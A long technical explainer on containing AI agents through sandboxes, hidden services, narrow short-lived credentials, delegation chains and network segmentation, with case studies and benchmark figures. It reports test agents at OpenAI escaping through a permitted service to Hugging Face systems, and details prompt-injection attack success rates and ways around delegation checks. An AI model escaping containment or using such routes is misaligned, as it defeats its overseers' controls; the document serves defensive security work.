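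Claude Code's sandbox has large gaps as normally installed. It is off by default, whereas the code editor Zed forbids network requests from its agent's terminal and fetch tools unless the user agrees. Claude Code's sandbox also covers only shell commands, so its allowlist doesn't limit Claude Code's web-fetching tool or any local MCP servers. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless someone has changed that setting.

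An operator can run all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine, which also covers the tools and servers. Anthropic warns that anything the agent can read can still leak if the setup allows outbound access. Stronger isolation may also hide the agent from the people defending the network. Corporate security teams found that their software could not monitor activity inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets them retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not live monitoring.

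### Services that stay hidden until the caller proves its identity

Restricting one agent's outbound connections doesn't protect a database from the hundreds of other machines that can contact it. Ordinarily a caller connects to a database before logging in, so a flaw in the login code could endanger even the 38 databases that rejected the delivery agent's credential. A software-defined perimeter protects the database's side of the connection by requiring the caller to prove its identity to a separate controller first. The caller gets a route to the database only if the controller's policy allows it.

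The Cloud Security Alliance developed the specification, and there are several ways to build such a perimeter. In one, a gateway ignores every packet until it receives one with valid cryptographic proof of who sent it. OpenZiti, an open-source system developed mainly by NetFoundry, instead carries traffic through its own routers. If the delivery agent needs the orders database, the basic arrangement works like this:

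1. An administrator registers the agent and the database with the controller. Each of them creates a private key, uses a one-time token to enrol, and receives a certificate that serves as its machine identity.
2. Software beside the database logs in to the controller and opens an outbound connection to an OpenZiti router. It keeps that connection open and waits.
3. The agent's software logs in to the controller with its own certificate. The controller lists only the services that the agent may use.
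4. The agent asks for the orders database. The controller checks its policy and returns a session token and the routers that the agent may use.
5. The agent connects to one of those routers and presents the token. The routers join its traffic to the connection that the database's software already opened.

Because the database's side makes only outbound connections, its firewall can refuse all inbound ones. An intruder elsewhere on the network who scans the database's machine finds no open port and can't send anything to the login code. The database should still check the agent's credential and permissions after the connection is made.

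The perimeter doesn't stop misuse by a permitted caller, such as a delivery agent that a customer's message has manipulated. Controlling outbound connections and hiding the database therefore solve different problems, and the agent's permissions matter as much as before.

### Dependence on the controller

The controller and the routers must accept connections from callers, so they remain exposed. Anyone who takes over the controller can create identities and rewrite policies for every service behind it.

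Suppose a company has 200 internal services, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance per year that an intruder breaks in through a flaw, at a cost of $100,000. The expected loss is

200 × 0.001 × $100,000 = $20,000 a year.

The company then hides all 200 behind a controller that also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a break-in. If taking over the controller gives full access to everything, the expected loss is

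0.001 × (200 × $100,000) = $20,000 a year.

The average hasn't changed, but the worst single event now costs $20 million instead of $100,000.

The result is much better if every service keeps its own login. An intruder who takes over the controller then gains only routes to the services and still has to find a flaw in one of them. The company's expected loss in that case is the original $20,000, but the controller is compromised in only one case in a thousand, so the expected loss is $20 a year. The real figure would be higher because this ignores stolen identities and flaws in the routers. Companies lose most of the advantage if they let the perimeter's identity replace each service's login, which is tempting because it saves users from logging in twice.

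A single controller is easier to patch quickly and guard closely than 200 services. A company should keep the controller's administrative functions on a separate network, give few people access to them, and store a record of policy changes where the controller can't alter it. A controller that is available 99.9% of the time is still down for almost nine hours a year, and during that time callers generally can't start new sessions with any of the services. Running several controllers reduces this risk, though they all need the same protection.

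### Every permitted destination brings its own reach

The controller is one kind of intermediary, a service that forwards or carries out requests for others. Many allowlists include intermediaries because they seem safer than open internet access. A common example is a package proxy, which downloads software libraries for machines without their own internet connection.

GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) argues that people usually judge an allowlist entry by the data that could leave through it and forget that anyone who takes over the permitted service also gains that service's connections. The same problem affects hosted sandboxes, tool servers, and systems that build and test code automatically.

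Suppose a sandbox's allowlist has four entries, all internal services: a package proxy, a code store, a log collector and a clock. The code store can contact 12 build machines, the log collector can contact 3 storage servers, and the clock can contact nothing. If the package proxy can contact the whole internet, so can anyone in the sandbox who takes it over. If the proxy can contact only 3 package registries, the same allowlist exposes 4 + 12 + 3 + 3 = 22 resources, assuming that none of them leads any further.

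In July 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI escaped through a permitted internal service and reached production systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face confirmed the intrusion in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Anthropic's test failures had a simpler cause. A miscommunication gave three instances of its models internet access, according to ITPro's *The OpenAI and Anthropic containment breaches are a bit spooky*.

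GitLab recommends four protections for package proxies, and they apply to most other intermediaries:

- **Limit the intermediary's own outbound connections.** A package proxy needs to contact only the registries it serves. It should also only download from them, because a registry that accepts uploads is another way to send data out.
- **Close its administrative functions to clients.** A machine that only downloads files has no reason to call functions that change the proxy's settings or issue new credentials.
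- **Watch it.** Normal traffic through a package proxy is monotonous, with short connections and small downloads that mostly succeed. Security staff should get an alert when a connection stays open, when large amounts of data move outwards, when a client asks for many packages that don't exist, or when any client calls an administrative function.
- **Secure it as if it faced the internet.** If an untrusted agent can contact an internal service, so can whoever controls that agent. The service needs the same patching and hardening as a public website.

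OpenAI has adopted similar measures. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that removing direct internet access was not enough, because shared services and private links can provide an indirect path. The company's new rules prohibit "direct or transitive" internet access for high-risk workloads. Workflows that need web content can use a service that stores copies of it. The company is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that high-risk workloads can still contact. It monitors approved connections for signs of intrusion and unusual volumes of data, and is adding controls to stop workloads from changing their own network boundaries.

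High-risk workloads also get two layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one at the surrounding group of machines. If both layers allow connections through the same intermediary, an attacker who takes over that intermediary gets past both. The restrictions on supporting services therefore matter at least as much as the second layer.

### The dispute over OpenAI's sandbox

Security specialists disagree about whether the Hugging Face-OpenAI incident discredits sandboxing. In TechTarget's *What CISOs should take from the Hugging Face-OpenAI incident*, Jen Waltz, founder of the consultancy Imajenative, argues that the sandbox worked as designed but the environment around it did not. Rich Mogull, chief analyst at the Cloud Security Alliance, calls it "a sandbox with a hole" in a system that apparently nobody was monitoring. Both want companies to keep using sandboxes. Waltz's distinction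 doesn't help much in designing one, because any service the agents are allowed to contact is within their reach, whether or not it is considered part of the sandbox.

Others criticise how OpenAI ran its tests. In *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), published by the security research firm IANS, adviser Jake Williams calls one of OpenAI's oversights "nothing short of negligence". His colleague Jessica Hebenstreit points to missing controls that could have prevented the breach. OpenAI had failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). ITPro suggests that OpenAI perhaps should have tested such a capable model with no outside network connection.

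Gadi Evron, chief executive of the security company Knostic, wants to rely less on sandboxes. He argues in Piracy Monitor's *First publicly documented fully autonomous attack by an AI model* that agents will always find neglected systems or unknown flaws to use, so organisations need controls within the agents to monitor their actions and decisions. He gets some support from OpenAI, which considers the incident a failure of alignment (the model's tendency to act as its developers intend) as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

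Evron is right that no allowlist can rule out an unknown flaw in a permitted service. But controls that watch behaviour also miss things. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code reviews actions before they run and lets through about 17% of those that go beyond what the user wanted. The criticism of OpenAI's controls is better supported than the claim that sandboxing failed. GitLab attributes the escape to an intermediary that could contact the whole internet. A short list of permitted destinations would have closed that route even if nobody knew about the flaw, though the agents might still have found another.

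## Limiting credentials and delegated authority

Many tokens are bearer tokens, which a service accepts from whoever presents them. Someone who copies such a token from the delivery agent can use it from another machine, where the agent's firewall rules don't apply. If the token opens a database inside the company, the thief still needs a route to that database, but a cloud service open to the whole internet is already within reach, and the token supplies both the credential and the permission.

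Companies have many such credentials. The security company Palo Alto Networks found an average of 109 machine identities for every human one, according to Help Net Security's *Machine identities outnumber humans 109 to 1*. More than half of the respondents could not consistently enforce least privilege for service accounts, the accounts that programs use. Executives tended to believe their companies did enforce it, because they were thinking mainly of people's access. Palo Alto Networks sells products for this problem. The ratio also doesn't show how much each identity can reach.

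### Issuing an identity without a stored password

Administrators have traditionally put a program's password in a configuration file, where it may stay for years and where anyone who can read the file can copy it. SPIFFE, an open standard for machine identities, removes the stored password. In SPIRE, the software most closely associated with the standard, the delivery agent would get its identity like this:

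1. A helper program on the agent's machine proves to a central server which machine it is running on, for example with a document that the cloud provider has signed.
2. The delivery agent starts and asks the helper for an identity. It doesn't need a password for this.
3. The helper asks the operating system which program is calling, and compares the answer with the programs that an administrator has registered.
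4. If they match, the helper hands over a private key and a certificate with the program's name, such as `spiffe://shop.example/delivery-agent`. The certificate lasts an hour by default, and the helper replaces it before it expires.

The agent can then connect to the database by mutual TLS. In ordinary TLS, the encryption behind secure websites, only the server has to present a certificate. In mutual TLS the caller presents one too, and proves that it holds the matching private key by signing part of the opening exchange. The key never crosses the network, so someone who records the traffic can't impersonate the agent. An intruder who runs code inside the agent's process can still obtain a valid identity, because the helper can't distinguish that code from the program it recognises.

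### Tying a token to its recipient and its holder

Many services use OAuth tokens instead of certificates. A token can name its audience, the service the issuer intended it for, as well as its scope. If the delivery agent presents a token to a malicious tool server and five other services accept the same token, the server's operator can use it at all five. If each service accepts only tokens that name that service as the audience, all five will reject a token issued for the tool server.

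Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires a client to name the server for which it wants a token, and requires the server to refuse tokens not meant for it. The protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a server from passing the client's token on to another service, for which it must obtain a separate token. The protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that if a server forwards tokens unchecked, a thief could bypass limits on the number of requests, and the logs might attribute the requests to the wrong program.

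Naming the audience in a token doesn't stop a thief from using it at the right service. To prevent that, the issuer has to tie the token to its holder, a method called proof of possession. The client keeps a private key and signs each request with it, and the service refuses requests without a matching signature. RFC 9449 is an internet standard for this, and a draft, IETF's *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (2026), specifies how to use such keys when one program acts for another. The protection depends on where the client keeps the key, because a thief who copies a file containing both the token and the key can use them as easily as a bearer token.

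### Ninety days or fifteen minutes

A 90-day key is valid for 8,640 times as long as a 15-minute token. If a credential leaks at a random moment in its lifetime, the thief has half that lifetime left on average, which is 45 days for the key and seven and a half minutes for the token.

The damage doesn't fall by the same factor. A thief copying 20 records a second would need 83 minutes to copy a database of 100,000 customer records.

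| Time left on the credential | Records copied |
|---|---|
| 90 days | 100,000 |
| 1 day | 100,000 |
| 1 hour | 72,000 |
| 15 minutes | 18,000 |
| 1 minute | 1,200 |

Cutting the key's lifetime from 90 days to one day does nothing against this thief, though it does help against someone who finds the key weeks later in an old log or a public code repository. To limit a theft in progress, the lifetime has to be shorter than the time the theft takes. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) recommends lifetimes of one to ten minutes for tokens that pass between services and agents.

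Short-lived credentials make every machine identity depend on the issuer. At 109 machine identities per person, a company with 1,000 employees has 109,000 of them. If each renews a token every 15 minutes, the issuer handles about 121 requests a second, and an outage longer than 15 minutes locks them all out.

The issuer can also revoke a token before it expires, but this takes effect immediately only if the service checks with the issuer on every request. Many services check the token's signature and expiry time themselves, which is faster, but they then accept a revoked token until it expires. Model Context Protocol notes that revoking a token that carries every privilege disrupts every workflow that uses it, which gives staff a reason to hesitate during an attack.

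A short access token lifetime gives little protection if a thief also steals the means of renewal. OAuth clients often hold a refresh token, which they exchange for a new access token when the old one expires. Whoever has the refresh token can usually keep doing this until someone revokes it. For clients that can't keep a secret, such as an application on a user's laptop, the Model Context Protocol requires the issuer to replace the refresh token each time the client uses it. If the thief and the real client both present the same refresh token, the issuer can detect the copying, but only at the second attempt. A thief who uses the token first can therefore keep access all weekend if the real client is idle until Monday.

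Agents make refresh tokens more common. The July 2026 version of MCP explains how clients can request them, and *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) connects this with agents that keep working long after the user's last interaction.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Drift is an AI chat agent from Salesloft, a sales-software company. Many businesses had connected it to Salesforce, a cloud service for customer records, and Drift held the OAuth tokens for those connections. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), an advisory from Google, reports that an intruder used the tokens to export large volumes of data between 8 August and at least 18 August 2025. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. CyberScoop reported that a single token stolen from Salesloft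 had given the intruder access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift.

The intruder counted the records in each category and exported data about users, support cases and sales. The intruder then searched the data for passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. A customer who had pasted a password into a support request may therefore have exposed a system that had no connection to Drift.

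Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the first known theft. This did not invalidate the passwords in the stolen data, so Google advised the victims to search their records for secrets and replace any they found.

Google later confirmed that the intruder had also taken tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The tokens gave access only to accounts specifically connected to Drift, so the intruder could not use them to read other mailboxes at the same company.

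Some improvements to the controls on the Salesforce tokens would have helped much more than others. The table gives the likely effect of each, inferred from what the intruder did.

| Change | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Access tokens that last 15 minutes | Little, because ThaiCERT's *UNC6395 Targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth Token Theft Campaign* (2025) describes the theft of refresh tokens too |
| Tokens that work only at Salesforce | None, because the intruder used them at Salesforce |
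| Tokens that work only from Drift's own addresses | Salesforce would have refused the intruder's known addresses |
| Tokens tied to a key that Drift stores elsewhere | The stolen tokens would have been useless without the key |
| No permission to read support cases | The cases, and any passwords in them, would have stayed out of reach |

Of the 20 addresses that Larsen and colleagues published, 18 were exits from Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and the other two belonged to hosting services. A rule accepting connections only from Drift's own servers would have blocked all 20, but not an intruder working from inside those servers. Narrower permissions limit what an intruder can reach from any address, and customers could have asked before the attack whether a sales chat tool needed to read support cases.

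### Passing authority from one agent to another

Drift's customers gave their authority to one outside company, but an agent may pass the authority it receives to other systems. Suppose Maria asks an agent to arrange a business trip. The agent asks a sub-agent to book the flights, and the sub-agent calls a booking tool. Passing part of one's authority to another person or system is called delegation. If the agent and sub-agent each forward Maria's token, all three systems can do whatever that token allows.

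Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, describe a better method, the internet standard RFC 8693:

1. The sub-agent receives a token from the agent that called it.
2. It sends this token to the authorization server, which issues the tokens. It also proves its own identity, names the booking tool as the destination, and may state the scope it wants.
3. The server checks the request against its policy and returns a new token. The one in the standard's example lasts a minute.
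4. The sub-agent presents the new token to the booking tool.

With impersonation, the new token names only Maria, so the tool can't distinguish the sub-agent from her. With delegation, the token names Maria as the person represented and the sub-agent as the current actor. It can also list earlier actors, such as the agent that called the sub-agent.

Such a list records who passed the authority on but doesn't reduce that authority. The standard lets the server issue a narrower token but doesn't require it to, so the fourth actor's token may carry the same scope as the first actor's. Jones and colleagues also call earlier actors "informational only" and exclude them from access decisions, so a tool isn't allowed to refuse a request because the first agent is untrusted.

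A request can cover more access than its sender intended. If the sub-agent asks for "read" and "send" and names both a file store and a mail server, it is asking for both rights at both places, including the right to read the mail. Separate requests would avoid this. The standard also does not link the new token to the old one, so if Maria's token is revoked, the sub-agent's may keep working until it expires.

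Prasad and colleagues propose to make the record more useful by defining six ways to carry the list of actors. In three of them, each actor signs its own step. A recipient could then base a decision on the path a request had taken. Signatures make the list harder to forge, but they don't narrow the scope. The version published in June 2026 was still a draft.

MCP's current authorization rules can widen an agent's access over time. The rules are optional, and they don't apply to tool servers that run on the user's own machine and communicate directly with the client, which take their credentials from the environment. Where the rules do apply, a server that rejects a call for lack of permission should name the missing scope. The client then requests a new token that covers that scope and everything it requested before. An agent that reads files, later edits one and then sends an email ends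 up with a token for all three actions, although the email needed only one. In this way, an agent can gradually acquire the combination of properties that Meta's Rule of Two is meant to prevent.

The Model Context Protocol has this rule because a client that dropped its old scopes would have to request them repeatedly. An operator can limit the accumulation of scopes by starting each task with a new, narrow token. In its first request, the client requests every scope on the server's published list if the server doesn't specify which scope it needs, so the agent's starting authority depends on how short the server's developer kept that list.

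### The Agentic Principal Chain

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes the Agentic Principal Chain, a design in which authority can only shrink as agents pass it on. A principal is any person or agent in the chain. A gateway outside the model checks every tool call and keeps the session's record, so an agent can't alter its own limits.

Each principal has a scope *S* = (*R*, *A*, *D*, *X*). *R* is the set of permitted resources, *A* the permitted types of action, *D* the permitted classes of data, and *X* the prohibited combinations of actions. When one agent delegates to another, the gateway combines the first agent's scope with the scope of the second agent's role:

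*S*₁ ⊓ *S*₂ = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂).

When one agent delegates to another, the second agent can use only the permissions that both hold, and it is bound by the prohibitions on either. Suppose Maria's agent may read her calendar and mail, and the sub-agent's role allows it to read calendars and flight prices. The sub-agent can then read only her calendar, because the agent that delegated to it had no access to flight prices. The first agent in a chain therefore needs every permission that any later agent will use, which makes it the most dangerous one to lose control of.

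The gateway also enforces budgets that can only fall along the chain. They limit how deep the delegation goes, how many irreversible actions the session may take and how much computing it may use, among other things. The budget for blast radius gives each resource a score from 0 to 1. If β(*p*) is a principal's ceiling and *u*(*p*) the amount already used, then its largest blast radius is

BR(*p*) = the resources *r* in *R*(*p*) for which blast(*r*) ≤ β(*p*) − *u*(*p*).

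Muruaga's illustrative scores are 0.14 for a calendar entry, 0.40 for a team document, 0.72 for a customer's personal record, 0.78 for an outgoing email and 0.88 for a production database. By default, each delegation multiplies the ceiling by 0.7. If all the agents have permission for all five resources, and the first agent has already changed one calendar entry, the limits are:

| Agent | Ceiling | Used | Left | Resources it can still affect |
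|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.86 | All except the production database |
| Its sub-agent | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.56 | Calendar entry, team document |
| The sub-agent's own sub-agent | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.35 | Calendar entry |

Muruaga's monotonicity theorem states that this set never grows from one principal to the next:

BR(*pᵢ*) ⊆ BR(*pᵢ*₋₁).

The proof considers one delegation, and the same argument applies to every later one. The new agent's resources are a subset of its parent's, because the gateway intersected them. Its ceiling is no higher than its parent's, and the amount it has used is no lower, because it inherits its parent's figure. It therefore has no more budget left than its parent, so any resource that fits within its remaining budget also fits within its parent's.

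A sub-agent has to inherit the amount its parent has already used. Suppose an agent has used 0.9 of a ceiling of 1.0, leaving 0.1. If its new sub-agent had a ceiling of 0.7 and started from zero, the sub-agent could affect a team document that the parent no longer could, and any agent could refill its budget by creating a sub-agent. The gateway also has to keep the figures up to date, or a parent that used more after delegating could have less left than its sub-agent.

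The theorem compares an agent with its parent and doesn't limit the total that several sub-agents can use. Ten sub-agents with 0.56 left each could together use 5.6, unless the gateway deducts all their use from one account. The theorem also applies only to the resources in an agent's scope. In Mark Miller's terms, it limits permission, not authority, so it doesn't cover paths such as the invoice agent's route through the ticket system.

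The prohibited combinations address the harm that individually permitted actions can do together. The gateway records every type of action taken in the session. If *X* contains the pair "read confidential data" and "send externally", an agent that has done one can't do the other. An attacker might get around such a pair by having the agent copy the data into a shared file and then send it to a colleague, so the gateway can also forbid longer sequences. When sub-agents work at the same time, the gateway has to decide their requests one by one. Otherwise one agent could read while another sent, and neither check would account for the other action.

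Muruaga proves that no permitted sequence of actions leads to a prohibited outcome if every such outcome requires at least one pair of actions listed in *X*. The guarantee therefore depends on *X* covering every prohibited outcome. When he removed one pair from the list, the rate of successful data theft in one benchmark rose from zero to 39.9%.

### How well the chain stopped attacks

Muruaga reports 3,154 test cases, some of which overlap because two groups draw on the same AgentDojo tasks. The most demanding test used 609 combinations of a user's task and an attack. For this test, Muruaga assumed the attacker fully controlled the model, and inserted the attacker's tool call immediately after the agent's first legitimate one.

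| Type of attack | Success without the chain | Success with the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the domain | 0% |
| Destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulation | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Eighteen attacks still succeeded. Twelve created a false calendar event during a task that also involved writing something, so the gateway treated the event as a permitted type of action. Another four were able to delete files because the list of prohibited pairs did not include reading and then deleting.

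On InjecAgent, another benchmark, the chain blocked all 544 attempts to steal data but let through 308 of the 510 attempts to cause direct harm (60.4%). These attacks needed only one permitted action with harmful arguments, and the chain does not examine arguments. To stop these attacks, an operator would have to add limits on the arguments of each call, such as those in Progent.

The agent also became less useful. Across 949 combinations, its rate of completing the user's task fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve them. The largest drop under the strict setting was in banking, where completion fell from 68.8% to 50.0%.

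Muruaga also compared the chain with an earlier version of Progent. Neither let any attack succeed in the domains he compared, and the agents were about equally useful under both. The chain's main advantage should therefore appear when agents delegate, but the evidence for this is the weakest. AgentDojo's tasks involve a single agent. The delegation tests were 99 scripted scenarios with two to eight steps, all of which gave the expected result. They show that the software follows its rules, but not that a group of real agents could get much work done under them.

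All the results come from Muruaga, who designed the system. He wrote the policy for each domain, corrected faulty policies before the final runs, and devised the attacks meant to get around the chain. He acknowledges that the benchmarks are synthetic and that he has no data from companies using the design. His code is public, so others can repeat the tests.

The guarantees assume that no attacker can compromise the gateway, the policy software, the identity provider, the signing keys or the audit log. They also cover only one session at a time, so an agent can get past the list of combinations by reading a secret in one session and sending it in the next.

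Every call must also go through the gateway. If a sub-agent finds an old database password in a configuration file and has a route to the database, it can connect directly, and none of the chain's rules apply. The operator should therefore keep the real credentials inside the gateway, give the agents tokens that work only there, and block their direct routes to the tools.

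## Dividing the network so that one compromise stays small

Outbound control and narrow credentials limit one system at a time, and eventually someone will make a mistake in one of them. Dividing the network limits what an intruder gains from that mistake. Engineers split the machines into segments, groups that can communicate internally but reach other machines only through permitted connections. An intruder who takes over one machine can move around its segment but needs a usable permitted connection to leave it.

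### From subnets to single programs

The coarsest common division is the subnet, a range of network addresses such as the 256 from 10.0.5.0 to 10.0.5.255. Machines in the same subnet usually contact each other directly, while traffic to another subnet goes through a router, where a firewall can block it. A company might put staff laptops in one subnet and servers in another, and let the laptops contact only the web servers. This takes a handful of rules and equipment that the company probably already owns. It doesn't stop an intruder on one server from contacting another server in the same subnet, because that traffic never passes through the firewall. Without firewall rules, subnets don't restrict traffic between them either, and most of the enterprise networks that Xie and colleagues surveyed had no such rules on their internal links.

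Factories and power plants often contain controllers that nobody can patch and that execute any command they receive. Under IEC 62443, a series of international standards for industrial control systems, engineers group such equipment into zones that share security requirements. They group the channels between zones into conduits, which have their own requirements. They then assess the risk to each zone and set a target level of protection, from 1 (against accidental misuse) to 4 (against skilled attackers with extensive resources).

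In a bottling plant, the controllers on the filling line might form one zone, the database of production figures a second, and the office computers a third. The conduit between the controllers and the database carries readings out but no commands in. An intruder in the office might then read yesterday's output but couldn't stop the line by that route. Most of the effort goes into the survey, since somebody has to find every channel, including the modem a supplier installed for remote repairs. A wrong traffic rule can also block an alarm, so engineers may have to wait for a planned shutdown to install the new rules.

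Microsegmentation applies rules to individual workloads, meaning programs or small groups of programs that do one job. The delivery agent's machine might share a subnet with 49 other servers, but the agent needs only the orders database and a few other services. A rule for that workload permits those connections and refuses the rest, even within the subnet. A network of 1,000 machines has 999,000 possible pairs of caller and destination. If each machine needs five destinations, only 5,000 of those pairs, or about 0.5%, have to stay open.

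Somebody has to maintain those 5,000 permissions, usually by writing rules for roles ("web servers may contact order databases") instead of single machines. In *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust* (2025), guidance mainly for US government agencies, CISA compares five places to enforce such rules and expects most organisations to need a combination.

| Where the rule applies | Main advantage | Main drawback |
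|---|---|---|
| Routers and firewalls | Works for old equipment that can't run new software | Little information about the user or program behind the traffic |
| The machine itself | Still works when a laptop leaves the office | Needs software on every machine, which many devices can't run |
| The platform that runs containers (packaged programs) | Fits automated deployment | Often tied to one platform |
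| The software that runs virtual machines | Resembles familiar network rules | Often tied to one product |
| The cloud provider | Close integration with the provider's services | Often tied to that provider |

An intruder with full control of a machine can turn off its firewall rules. The firewall on the destination machine still works, so each machine should restrict incoming connections as well as outgoing ones.

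### Copies of a service that each serve some customers

Even with careful network rules, one compromise can affect all of a company's customers if they depend on the same database. Dividing the service into cells limits the damage. Each cell is an independent copy of the whole service, with its own servers, database and credentials, and serves only some of the customers. Amazon Web Services promotes this design for large cloud services.

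Suppose the delivery company splits its 100,000 customer records among 20 cells and gives each cell's agent a credential for only that cell's 5,000 records. The agent in the first section deleted 12,000 records in the ten minutes before a monitor stopped it. At the same rate and with the same monitor, an agent limited to one cell would delete all 5,000 of its records in about four minutes and then have no more to delete.

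Cells need more equipment because they can't share spare capacity. If one large pool needs three spare servers and each of the 20 cells needs one, the company pays for 20 spares instead of three. Reports about the whole company have to draw on 20 databases, and the program that collects the data can reach every cell. The cells also share the router that sends each customer to the right cell, so it should do as little else as possible. Cells protect against a faulty update only if the operator doesn't install it in all of them at once.

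Some operators use a variation called shuffle sharding, in which each customer gets a random pair of servers. Twenty servers make 190 possible pairs. If one customer's requests crash both servers in a pair, about one customer in 190 loses both servers. If the servers were divided into ten separate cells of two, one customer in ten would. But shuffle sharding exposes more customers to theft, because an intruder who controls both servers in a pair can read the data of everyone who uses either of them. Those customers are spread across 37 of the 190 pairs and make up 19% of the total, compared with 10% for an ordinary cell.

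### Unequal segments and the server that joins them

In a flat network, one with no internal divisions, an intruder on one of 1,000 machines can reach the other 999. Dividing the network into 20 equal segments with no connections between them reduces that number to 49.

Real segments are rarely equal. If the first compromise is equally likely to happen on any machine, it falls in a segment of *n* machines with probability *n*/*N*, where *N* is the total. The expected size of the affected segment is therefore

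Σ *n*² / *N*, summed over all the segments.

With one segment of 500 machines and ten of 50, this gives (500² + 10 × 50²) / 1,000 = 275. The company has 11 segments, yet an average compromise affects more than a quarter of its machines. Splitting the large segment in half reduces the figure to 150. Splitting all ten small segments in half takes ten new boundaries instead of one and reduces it only to 262.5. An additional boundary therefore usually helps most in the largest segment.

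The formula treats all machines alike. If compromises are more likely to start on staff laptops than on servers, each segment's size needs weighting by the chance that a compromise starts there. A small segment can also be worth making to protect a particular machine. In a flat network, a compromise anywhere can reach the payment server. If the payment server is in a segment of 50 machines, only the 5% of compromises that start in that segment can reach it directly.

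These figures assume that nothing joins the segments, but something nearly always does. The control plane consists of the systems that configure and command all the others, such as update, identity and management servers. To do its job, a management server needs a route to every segment and a credential that works there. Suppose an intruder in any of the 20 equal segments has a 5% chance of taking over the management server. The expected number of other machines within reach is then

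0.95 × 49 + 0.05 × 999 = 96.5.

One server has almost doubled the expected reach. Making the segments smaller now helps less, because the expected reach would still be about 50 even if every machine had its own segment. The table compares three improvements.

| Change | Expected number of other machines reached |
|---|---|
| None | 96.5 |
| Split every segment in half | 72.75 |
| Halve the chance of taking over the management server | 72.75 |
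| Use two management servers, each for ten segments | 71.5 |

The first improvement requires 20 new boundaries, while the others require work on one or two servers. Two management servers achieve the result in the table only if they have separate credentials and neither can command the other.

CISA notes that a management network is often particularly trusted, and ideally has strict controls and monitoring to match. Administrators should sign in to it from dedicated computers, and the managed machines should be able to reach it only as needed for updates and reports. An AI agent that restarts failed servers across the company is also part of the control plane, and it reads logs and tickets that outsiders can influence. If that raises the chance of a takeover to 20%, the expected reach is 239 machines. Using a separate agent for each segment, with a credential that works only there, would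 keep the figure at 49 as long as no text passes from one agent to another.

### NotPetya at Maersk

On 27 June 2017, attackers used the update system of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, to distribute destructive software known as NotPetya. The program's customers had separate networks and no business with each other, but they all accepted updates from the same supplier. Maersk, the Danish shipping company, was one of the victims. Employees later told the journalist Andy Greenberg that the company had M.E.Doc on a single computer in Odessa.

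NotPetya spread inside a network in two ways. It exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing that Microsoft had patched in March, and it collected passwords from each infected machine's memory and used them to log in elsewhere. Even a fully patched computer could be infected if NotPetya had an administrator's password. Both methods needed a network route to the next machine, and a segment boundary could have blocked that route.

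Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said at Davos in January 2018 that the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days. Maersk put its losses at $250 million to $300 million.

According to Greenberg's account, Maersk had about 150 domain controllers, the servers that hold a Windows network's accounts and permissions. They copied their data to one another, so the loss of any one would not have mattered. NotPetya wiped all of them except one in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected before the attack. Maersk had no other surviving backup of these servers and rebuilt its network from that machine. The copying protected against independent failures but gave almost no protection against software that could reach every server.

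Greenberg also reports that some of Maersk's IT executives had pushed for a security redesign in 2016, largely because of weak segmentation. The company approved a budget, but senior IT managers, whose bonuses didn't depend on the work, did not carry it out. The account relies heavily on unnamed employees. Nobody can say how many of the 45,000 PCs better segmentation would have saved, because that depends on which connections Maersk would have allowed between segments and how it would have protected its administrators' passwords.

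### Simulations and a sponsored test

Most numerical evidence on segmentation comes from simulation, because researchers can't attack a working network a thousand times with different boundaries. Working at MIT Lincoln Laboratory under a US Air Force contract, Wagner, Şahin and colleagues simulated a network of 250 machines for *Quantifying the mission impact of network-level cyber defensive mitigations* (2017). In the simulation, teams of users pass requests for air operations through three database servers, which takes three days without interruptions. When one of their machines is attacked, they can't use it until the defender has cleaned it. Each result comes from 1,500 runs.

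| Network | Share of time the mission's machines were available | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| No division | 85.2% | 9 days |
| Four segments | 96.8% | 9 hours |
| Finer divisions (four designs) | 97.2% in the best design | 10 hours to 2.4 days |

The delay for the undivided network is an underestimate, because the simulation stopped after 30 days and many missions had not finished by then. Results also varied much less from run to run in the divided networks.

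Finer divisions were not reliably better than four segments. With two of the four finer divisions, machines were available slightly less often on average than in the undivided network, although delays were still much shorter. Wagner and colleagues warn administrators that a badly chosen fine division can harm security.

Part of the benefit is built into the simulation. Wagner and colleagues assume that the number of infected devices in a segment grows as

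*I*(*t*) = *I*(0) × e^(*βNt*),

where *N* is the number of devices in the segment, *t* is the time and *β* is the infection rate. With *β* at 0.00034 per day, in the middle of their range, one infected device becomes 164 after 60 days in a segment of 250. In a segment of 62, it becomes fewer than four. Small segments therefore slow the infection by assumption. An intruder with an administrator's password, or an automated attack that tries every machine within seconds, may take over a small segment just as fast as a large one.

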